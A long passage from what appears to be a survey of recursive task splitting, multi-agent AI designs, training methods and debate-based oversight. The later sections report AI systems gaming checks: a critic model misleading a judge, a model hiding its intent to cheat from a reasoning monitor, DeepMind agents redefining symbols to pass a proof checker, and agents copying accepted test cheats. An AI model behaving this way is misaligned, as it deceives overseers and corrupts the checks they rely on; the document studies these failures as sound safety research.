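Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls the model could make. In the table, "labels" refers to 50 questions that require classifying almost every line of a text, and "pairs" to 20 questions about pairs of entries. Scores are out of 100.

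| Arrangement | GPT-5, labels | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, labels | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no copies | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of copies | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Extra levels helped GPT-5 with pairs but made little difference with labels. They hurt Qwen3-Coder, which often wrote code with syntax errors, and its copies made the same kinds of errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) found that a second level also lowered the accuracy of two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In one comparison, running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

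Storing the text outside the prompt can account for most of the benefit. GPT-5 was tested on questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than it can read at once. It scored 88% with the text in a variable and no copies of itself to call, and 91% with one level of copies. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94% with the documents in a file.

The model still has to find a good way to split the task. On a set of long reasoning problems, one level of copies raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 39% to 51%, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26% to 6%. Hints about how to split the problems raised the overall score to 66% and the mathematics score to 32%. Costs are also hard to predict. The median run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer made the average higher.

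Code can combine results only when somebody can state the rule for combining them. It can count labels or join lists, but no short program can evaluate two transit designs from findings about their cost and usefulness. A copy still has to read and judge those findings.

### Notes for the next copy

Shared storage can also hold unfinished work. In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (Mitra and Ulukus, 2026), up to a set number of fresh copies of a language model work on the same question one after another. Each copy has the original text, a page of notes and any files that earlier copies saved, but not the earlier copies' full reasoning. To count events in a long transcript, the first copy might list every candidate event in a table, the second might check the table against the transcript, and the third might recount the events and answer. Each copy has instructions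 to audit its definitions and counts before answering.

This resembles Ought's relay of programmers, with two advantages. Each copy must save its evidence in a form the next one can inspect, and it gets a specific next step, which the programmers often lacked. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy rose on all four sets of questions, from 87% to 92% on the easiest and from 14% to 38% on the hardest, but the average cost per question was about 2.5 times as high. Mitra and Ulukus compared the chain only with one ordinary attempt, so the gain might come from the extra computation, or from tools that a single recursive model would also have.

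Notes can preserve mistakes as well as discoveries. If the first copy defines an event wrongly, later copies may check every row against the wrong definition. The instructions make this more likely because they require later copies to keep the structure of the first copy's table unless they can explain why it failed. The software also doesn't check that a copy has read the notes or done the audit.

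Notes are most useful for facts that a copy could not work out for itself. In one of Muku's tests, a project had two login modules that looked equally suitable, and only a past team decision determined which to use. Agents chose the wrong module in every run unless they had a record of that decision, in which case they always chose the right one and the small model did as well as the large one.

When many agents write to the same store at once, they may investigate the same lead or respond to each other endlessly. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a loop in which one agent records a finding, another responds to it, and the first replies. File locks can prevent agents from overwriting each other, but a loop like this needs a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings.

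### Let one agent do the writing

An agent that writes the whole result can see the choices it has already made. In June 2025, Yan argued for this design using the example of copying the phone game Flappy Bird. If one subagent draws the background and another makes the bird, the background may look like Super Mario and the bird may move the wrong way. Sending both subagents the full conversation would help them understand the task, but the bird and the background could still differ in style because neither subagent sees what the other is making.

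Yan therefore recommended a single agent working in one continuous thread. For tasks that outgrow its context, a second model can compress the history into the main events and decisions, though Yan warned that this is hard to get right.

A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a design that uses many agents but avoids parallel writing. A lead agent plans the research and usually sends out three to five subagents to search the web. It reads their findings, decides whether to search further, and writes the report. Another agent then adds the citations. On Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One test task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step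 at a time, and failed.

Anthropic's single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its groups of agents use about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the group's advantage may therefore come from doing more work, which is why Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams equal budgets. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that with the later Opus 4.6, subagents improved BrowseComp results by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The two tests differ, but the smaller gain is consistent with better models needing less help.

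A single writer may still not get the right material. When Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent is also a bottleneck. During a code review, one subagent may find a flaw in the login system that another needs to know about, and the lead has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. To lose less detail, Anthropic lets subagents save long results to files and send the lead a reference, as in the designs with shared storage.

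Anthropic has since become more cautious about subagents. Its *Building multi-agent systems* reports that some teams spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* advised developers on when to merge subagents back into the main agent. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), many companies had copied their organisation charts, with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns. Details got lost in the handoffs, and each team tested its own subagent, but nobody measured the overall result.

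The recommended replacement is one agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. KIberblick reports that this was often better than a team of subagents, and usually cheaper and faster. One customer measured about twice the speed. These results come from unnamed customers, with no published comparison under equal conditions, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled test. They also concern office processes that a single agent could handle.

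A single writer would be too slow for a very large job such as rewriting Bun. Cognition now lets a manager agent divide larger jobs among child agents, but Yan reports that managers tend to give overly detailed instructions about code they have little information on, and to write as if the child agents had the same information they do. Yan also notes that the best-known programs written by many agents at once, such as the C compiler and the web browser, had a simple test of success. In most software, someone also has to judge whether the result is what users want.

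## Can models be trained to split and recombine tasks?

In most of the systems described so far, people wrote the instructions for when to delegate and how to combine the results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that AI companies would instead train models to create and coordinate copies of themselves. Several groups have since tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely.

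The difficulty is telling which choices were good. A program or a person can often check the final result, but the model invents the subtasks as it goes, so nobody has an answer key for them. Suppose the task is to work out what a tram line will cost over 20 years. The copy at the root delegates three subtasks: the cost of building the line, the cost of running it, and the cost of closing roads during construction. In millions, the right figures are 600, 200 (10 a year for 20 years) and 50, which add up to 850. But the root adds 600, 10 and 50, and answers 660. Any of three faults could explain this:

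- The root split the task badly. It asked for "the running cost" without giving a period, and the copy gave the cost of one year.
- The copy got its subtask wrong. The root asked for the cost over 20 years, and the copy gave the cost of one year.
- The root combined the answers badly. It asked for the cost of one year, meaning to multiply it by 20, and forgot.

If every copy receives the reward for the final answer, all four get zero, including at least two that did their work correctly. When the final answer is right, a copy can be rewarded even if it made a mistake that the root happened to correct. Working out which decisions deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and it is as hard in a task tree as in a large organisation.

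### Training only the agent that delegates

One response is to leave the subagents out of the training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, did this for a model it describes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the lead agent's training treated their replies like any other outside information, such as a search result. The lead agent's reward had three parts:

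reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result. Because a lead agent can settle into doing everything itself, r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. That alone would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counted.

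Moonshot also limited the length of each run, counting only the steps taken by the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If three subagents take 4, 5 and 12 steps, the group counts as 12. Splitting the 12-step job evenly between two subagents would reduce the count to 6, while adding a fourth subagent with a trivial job would leave it at 12.

The trained system scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single Kimi K2.5 agent. But a single agent that cleared its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gain was available without subagents. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, the system raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score three to four and a half times as fast. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not published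 the full algorithm.

*HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach more completely. Its root agent solves mathematics problems in three steps. In each of the first two, it can send tasks to up to three subagents, which see only the text of their task and return a short report. In the third, it must answer. Each agent has a context of about 8,000 tokens, so the root and six subagents can use about 56,000 in total.

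Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first learned to imitate 5,466 successful runs by two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same reward applied to everything the root wrote, including its instructions to subagents and its final answer, but not to the subagents' own text.

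| Arrangement | Competition mathematics | Constructed problems | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 8,000 tokens, untrained | 37.1% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| One agent, 56,000 tokens, untrained | 41.8% | 59.7% | 24.6% |
| Delegating, untrained | 16.2% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Delegating, after imitation | 39.9% | 57.2% | 18.9% |
| Delegating, after reinforcement learning | 47.3% | 74.0% | 24.1% |

Before training, delegation cut the model's score on competition mathematics by more than half. After training, the model with delegation beat a single agent with the same total context. Its score when working alone hardly changed, so the improvement did not come simply from getting better at mathematics.

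The root mostly learned to request repeated attempts and checks. In one run, it gave three subagents the problem of counting the integers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for distinct positive integers a and b. They returned 69, 71 and 69, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. The root identified that they had excluded different numbers of primes and requested a recount. Three new subagents all returned the correct answer, 70.

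This is useful, but it means comparing answers to one question, not fitting different parts together. After training, the root split competition problems into subproblems much less often. It still split many of the constructed problems. However, Li and colleagues had made the ones intended for splitting by joining separate questions and adding up their answers, so combining the results took only arithmetic.

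### Scoring every copy

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO) trains every copy in the tree and gives each its own reward:

R = s + λ · (average success of its children)

Here s is the copy's success on its own task, from 0 to 1. A program checks this where it can, and otherwise an AI judge does. Applied to the tram example with λ = 0.4, the formula gives these rewards, assuming that the judge accepts one year's cost as a fair answer to the vague question:

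| Fault | Root | Building cost | Running cost | Road closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer to a subtask | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgotten multiplication | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rewards show when a subtask answer is wrong, but not whether a failure came from splitting the task badly or combining the answers badly. The same copy of the model is at fault in both cases, but it needs to learn something different in each.

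RAO then subtracts the root's average reward in other attempts at the same task. If that average is 0.5, a child with a reward of 1 gets a signal of +0.5, and a root with 0.4 gets −0.1. RAO also gives each level of the tree the same total weight, so that the many leaves don't outweigh the few copies above them. OpenAI's book-summarising model had trouble improving at those higher levels.

An experiment on a crafting game suggests that it matters both to reward each copy of the model separately and to give each level equal weight. With both, the model completed 89% of the test tasks. It completed 75% without the equal weights, 79% when every copy received the root's reward instead of its own, and 61% with neither. Another test rewarded parents for the number of children that succeeded instead of the children's average success. The model began launching many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks,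 and its success rate fell sharply after about 40 training steps.

The main comparison was with a single agent also trained with reinforcement learning. The crafting and web research tests used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the transcript test used a 30-billion-parameter one.

| Task | One agent | Delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, same difficulty as in training | 87% | 98% |
| Crafting, harder than in training | 20% | 88% |
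| Questions about long game transcripts (score from 0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% |

On the harder crafting tasks, the single agent succeeded at least once in 25 attempts only 48% of the time. The transcript comparison is less fair, because the single agent trained with a context too short for the documents and learned to search for keywords instead of reading. The web research test had only 50 questions, and delegating took 18 times as long on the questions both methods solved.

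Subtask results are easy to combine in crafting games. Making a beehive might require planks, which require logs. A subagent puts the planks it makes into an inventory that all the agents share, and the parent follows a recipe that lists exactly what it needs. Planks are interchangeable, so the subagents' choices can't conflict the way two halves of a program can.

### Criteria written before the work begins

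An AI judge's verdict on each subtask is costly, and a yes-or-no score can't separate a good answer from a barely adequate one. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, have the parent write weighted criteria for each subtask before the child starts. Once the child has finished, another call to the same model applies them:

s = g · (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Here g is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 if it did not, each c is a score from 0 to 1 on one criterion, and the weights w add up to 1. In the tram example, the criteria for the running cost might be "covers all 20 years" (weight 0.6) and "includes staff, power and repairs" (0.4). A figure that included all three costs but covered only one year would score 0.4, if the model counted the subtask as completed.

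The model must learn to write useful criteria, but the training can't simply reward high scores. One model writes the criteria, does the work and marks it, so it could learn to set itself easy tests. Lyu and colleagues therefore have the model attempt the same subtask eight times from the same starting point, and a program or an AI judge determines which attempts succeeded. For every pair of one success and one failure, the criteria incur a penalty of

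max(0, δ − s(success) + s(failure))

For example, with a margin δ of 0.2, the penalty is zero if the success scores at least 0.2 more than the failure. If the success scores 0.7 and the failure 0.6, the penalty is 0.1.

If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns a separate reward equal to the share of the tree's leaves that lie below the delegated subtask. For example, if six of the ten leaves in a successful task's tree lie below one subtask, delegating that subtask earns 0.6. If the whole task fails, every delegation earns zero.

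The method, SERA, was tested on the crafting game and on a cooking game in which agents prepare several dishes in a shared kitchen. The dishes may need the same knife or stove, and the task succeeds only when every dish is finished. All rows below use the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Crafting, average | Cooking, average | Cooking, hard | Cooking, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained agent | 33.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
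| Delegating, untrained | 26.4% | 16.8% | 0% | 0% |
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Own criteria, without training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Own criteria, with training in writing them | 74.8% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 5.4% |
| SERA (also rewards delegation) | 74.3% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 22.9% |

Learning to write criteria helped much more in cooking than in crafting. Rewarding delegation raised success on the hardest cooking tasks from about 5% to 23%, but made no clear difference in crafting. This suggests that how a task is split matters more when its parts compete for shared tools. SERA also needed about 36,000 calls to an external judge during training on the cooking game, compared with 148,000 for RAO.

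### What the criteria can miss

Criteria for one child may not cover conflicts with its siblings' work. In the stale-price example, a parent might require worker A to make reads faster and clear the cache in `update_price`, and worker B to write many prices to the database at once. Both patches would get full marks, but the merged program would still return old prices. SERA can give a copy a positive signal even when the tree as a whole fails, so training could reinforce both patches.

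The repeated attempts don't solve this, because they test only whether the subtask succeeded, not whether its result fits the other parts. Criteria written in advance have the same weakness as interfaces fixed in advance, since the parent could require B to clear the cache only if it could predict that A would create one.

SERA has two partial safeguards. The model scores each child against the final state of the game as well as the child's actions, so it may detect that another agent has taken a needed ingredient. The reward for delegation also depends on the whole task succeeding, which discourages splits whose parts clash but doesn't identify the detail that caused the clash. This reward is only a rough measure of how good a split is. A parent that passes its entire task to one child earns the full reward if the child succeeds, because every leaf then lies below that child.

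### Measuring combining separately

None of these training methods has a separate reward for combining. Lyu and colleagues train splitting, solving and evaluating as three skills, and combining falls under solving. Hermes rewards all of the root's work jointly, and Moonshot's method does the same for its lead agent. Moonshot keeps its subagents fixed, so improvements during training cannot come from subagents getting better at their subtasks, but the lead agent may have improved at splitting, combining or both. A direct test would keep the subtasks and their answers fixed and compare how well the model combines them before and after training. The experiments with RAO, SERA and Hermes do not include this test.

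Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) scored combining separately in *SwarmBench*, though not to train a model. They gave ten models the role of lead agent on 400 tasks, such as writing a long survey article from several papers. The lead agents could not use tools or answer by themselves. An AI judge rated how well each one split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Combining got the lowest ratings overall, and weaker models did especially badly at it. These ratings may not separate the skills cleanly, since a gap in the final answer can look like a combining error even if the lead agent never asked for the missing material.

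### Deeper trees and unfamiliar tasks

Some of the gains extend to deeper trees. RAO's training on the crafting game allowed up to six levels of delegation, but the model used as many as ten on harder tasks. Hermes trained with a single level. Letting its subagents delegate too raised its score on competition mathematics from 47.3% to 55.6%, although some of this may come from the extra computation. The version that had only imitated other models barely improved, from 39.9% to 40.8%. Wang found that a second level made two untrained open models less accurate, so training may remove that problem.

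These tests favour recursion because the subtasks resemble the original task. Crafting a plank, for example, takes the same skills as crafting a beehive. *Recursive Agent Optimization* acknowledges that many real tasks require different kinds of subtask, such as searching, writing code and checking it. It also trained a separate model for each domain, so its results don't show whether learning to delegate in a crafting game would help a model delegate when doing research.

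The evidence that training helps on unfamiliar tasks is weaker. After training on mathematics, Hermes's delegating agent did about as well on science questions as the untrained model alone. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained to lead subagents, came ninth of ten models in tests by Gao and colleagues. It ran more subagents at once than any other model and came second on two of the three tasks meant to test delegation, but it scored only 12 out of 100 on collecting web search results into a table, while GPT-5.4 scored 39. The software and subagents differed from those in Moonshot's own tests, which may explain much of its low ranking, but a skill that depends on familiar software is less useful.

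Written advice can also improve a lead agent without further training. Gao and colleagues had a model summarise what had worked in earlier runs, then gave the summary to the lead agent. GPT-5.4's score on long articles rose from 48 to 55, and the same advice helped four other models in 14 of 16 tests. But the earlier runs were on the same benchmark, so the advice may be less useful elsewhere.

Stronger models may also need less of this training. In the Hermes experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did at least as well delegating as working alone, without the training that Qwen3-4B needed. Apart from Kimi K2.5, the models trained in these studies had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the published methods would help the models that now do most delegated work.

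## Can someone who checks only the parts trust the whole?

The hope behind recursive task decomposition is that people can trust a result more easily if they endorse every step behind it. But even if they approve every step, the steps may not fit together, as with the two patches that were each correct but together returned an old price, or something may be missing, such as the river under the bridge. A checker can also ask whether the answer follows from the sub-answers, but can't tell from the sub-answers alone whether they are complete. OpenAI's labellers were in this position when they compared each summary only with its immediate inputs.

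### Judges who see one step

In 2019, Ought switched from having people solve problems in small pieces to having them evaluate other people's work in small pieces. This is a more modest goal, because only the checking has to be split up and an expert can do the difficult thinking without dividing it. In one design, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it, and one answered honestly while the other tried to make a false answer sound plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each question a different judge decided which expert's reply to believe.

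Ought (2020) published results from a simpler design. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Either way, the expert argued for the claim using subclaims and quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw a single step, either one subclaim with its quotes or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

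The experiment covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each and at least four judges per step. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the arguments, the best version of the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones.

But Ought chose that version after seeing the data. That version took roughly the lowest estimate that any judge gave for a step and required it to be above 23%. Another version took a less pessimistic estimate, a quarter of the way up from the lowest, and required it to be above 50%. It accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it was right 57% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

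The results depended so heavily on these settings because judges often disagreed about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average estimate above 50% even when the claim was false. Ought concluded that the method could catch some invalid arguments but was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The extra layer of subclaims didn't clearly improve accuracy, which was 69% with subclaims and 65% when judges saw the main claim directly with a few quotes. Ought's employees wrote the claims and arguments, so the results may not apply to other kinds of claims.

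The second version accepted nine false claims despite checking each step, and in eight cases the judges failed to notice that evidence was absent. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could respond only with quotes, and no quote from the review showed that this link was missing.

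Another argument claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and quoted phrases about "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review makes clear that the activists are immature adults, for example by mentioning that one is a college graduate. In such cases, according to Ought, the false claim looks more than 60% likely given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole text. The evidence against the claim is spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, while a rebuttal could quote only about 200 of them.

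Some true claims were rejected for a similar reason. One review spent a paragraph describing a woman's miserable day. The paragraph as a whole conveys that the film is good, but no single sentence does. Six of the 12 wrongly rejected claims rested on indirect or ambiguous evidence like this.

Ought expected larger trees to help because they can hold more evidence. But if every step must pass, longer sound arguments are also more likely to be rejected. If judges reject 10% of sound steps, they reject 34% of sound arguments with four steps and 96% of those with 30. Lowering the pass mark would let through more true claims, but also more false ones.

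### A flaw that nobody can find

A careful reader of the whole review could have found the errors in these arguments. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a worse case, in which both sides of a debate know that an argument contains an error but neither can find it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They discovered it while testing debate by having people argue about physics questions in front of a judge who knew less about the subject.

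The trick is to base a false claim on something nobody knows. Suppose a debater wants to defend "2 + 2 = 5", and there is a coin under a cup. The debater makes two statements:

1. The coin shows heads.
2. If the coin shows heads, then 2 + 2 = 5.

Together they imply the false claim, so at least one must be false. If the coin shows heads, the second is false. If it shows tails, the first is false and the second is true, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Nobody can tell which statement is false without lifting the cup. The debater can defend each statement in the same way, using another hidden coin, and exactly one of the resulting four statements is false. Each further round doubles the number of statements and halves the chance that any given one is false.

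| Rounds of splitting | Statements | Chance that a given statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |

In a real debate, the hidden coins correspond to relevant subclaims that are about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments from such subclaims for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

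The honest debater can say only that each statement in the dishonest argument has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. When the judge checks individual steps, all of them turn out to be right in the honest argument and almost all in the dishonest one. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides' largest disagreement about any single step was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

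Checking steps at random doesn't solve the problem. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 of them finds the error 20% of the time. If at least ten steps must be wrong for the argument to fail, the same 20 checks would find an error in a failing argument about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check nearly everything, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

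An expert might suspect an argument without finding its flaw. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime. A dishonest debater could still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Finding the false claim would require factoring the number, but the judge may realise that the debater has replaced an easy question with a very hard one. The physics arguments were less obviously suspicious. The experts' suspicion might come from having solved many similar problems, which is experience they couldn't easily convey to the judge.

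Barnes and Christiano expect the problem to limit amplification as well as debate. A reply under their post explains that a task tree may contain questions the model can't answer. Such a tree can look just like a good one unless someone expands all of it.

### Doubting without finding the flaw

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before it can support a case that an AI system is safe. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. Another, the estimator, acts as the critic but only has to say how likely each claim is, rather than find the flaw.

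1. The estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these don't match its earlier probability, the prover gains or loses points depending on whether it named the right direction.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats from the second step.
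5. At the lowest level, a person judges the claim, and the prover scores against that judgment.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, and both models know that exactly one is wrong but not which. The estimator can rate each subclaim 90% likely and still reject the main claim, because it knows they aren't all true. If the prover picks one, says that 90% is too low and sends it to a person, its expected gain is

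0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

The prover can gain only if it can tell where the estimator's probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator, using computation comparable to the prover's, can always find probabilities whose errors a dishonest prover can barely exploit. In code review, a reviewer could then doubt a huge, tangled function without finding a bug, and the programmer would have to supply good tests.

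An honest prover faces the opposite danger, because an estimator could also cast small doubts on every step of a correct argument. The method therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. If every subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must satisfy

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors are related. In an argument with 40 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 40, and the same 1% doubts could add up to a 40% chance of failure.

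If a claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it even when it is true. This protects people from dishonest arguments but makes the method less useful. The method saves work over checking a full argument only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each split. When every subclaim has to be right, ρ equals that number.

The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, so with ρ = 4 and five levels it is only 1/4,096. The original main theorem also defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version has the new definition.

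In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the method, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge that they haven't shown whether most questions have stable arguments. They prove that stable arguments exist when a claim rests on enough independent pieces of evidence, but people would need some way to tell whether the evidence is independent. The same difficulty limits voting among copies with shared errors.

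In a reply to that account, Barnes praised the technical work but said it didn't solve the original examples. The problem in those examples was how to accept a long, correct argument while rejecting an obfuscated one, and the new method may reject both. Barnes saw two ways forward. Stable arguments might be available for most things that models know, or a better method might detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one. Another reader asked what happens if the human judges are systematically biased. Irving replied that such a bias can make the full computation unsafe even before debate takes any shortcuts.

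### Tests with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first to train language models with this method. They used reading comprehension questions and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's probabilities didn't improve reliably, and the smallest prover's behaviour barely changed during training. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

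Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can teach. But the models were small, the trees were shallow, and the judgments came from another AI model instead of a person and were noisy. The experiment shows that the method is hard to train, but it didn't test whether the method handles hidden flaws, because it included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

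Simpler forms of debate have had more success. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one model to solve competition mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions, with a language model as judge. Training against the judge alone eventually made the solutions worse, because the model learned to fool the judge. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

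The critic also used bold type, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws to mislead the judge. Accuracy collapsed in early experiments, which the researchers stopped by limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, another mathematics experiment, the solutions improved, but the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct ones. The judge in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment saw the whole debate, so its success isn't evidence that people can safely judge isolated steps.

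### Do the stated steps explain the answer?

Approving a model's steps is useful only if the model used them to reach its answer. A model may settle on an answer because of something else, such as a hint in the question, and then write sensible reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2023) tested whether splitting questions into subquestions makes this less likely, using a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

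One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In one setup, the model reasoned step by step. In a second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in the same context. In a third, separate copies of the model answered the subquestions about the dog's breed, the size of that breed and the size of a pouch, without seeing the original question. A final copy then received the original question and the sub-answers.

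| Measure | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions, same context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after researchers added errors to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading cue in the prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

With separate contexts, the answer depended more on the stated steps and less on misleading cues, such as a user suggesting the wrong option. But accuracy was about four points lower than with ordinary reasoning. The model scored 79.7% when given worked examples but no written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the improvement from reasoning.

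The final copy of the model still receives the original question, including any misleading cue, and could ignore the sub-answers. Errors in the steps also do more damage when the answer depends more on them. Even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show that the model had generated every necessary subquestion.

Later work suggests that checking written reasoning can also make it less reliable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's reasoning to detect cheating on coding tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

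### When accepted work spreads cheating

Checking each part can also cause harm if the check accepts bad work that other agents then copy. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents wrote mathematical proofs for a program to check. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem without changing the theorem's text. This made an unproved conjecture trivially true, and the checker accepted the proof. The system saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The group soon used it to pass the check on all 34 remaining problems.

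Vaid studied this kind of spread in controlled experiments with programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. An agent could report the test, submit correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code designed to pass it. Working alone, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. When they could see a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

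The effect varied between models. When they could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra agents 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

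In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. For accepted cheats, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Agents may have taken the label "accepted" as permission, but even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest code always failed.

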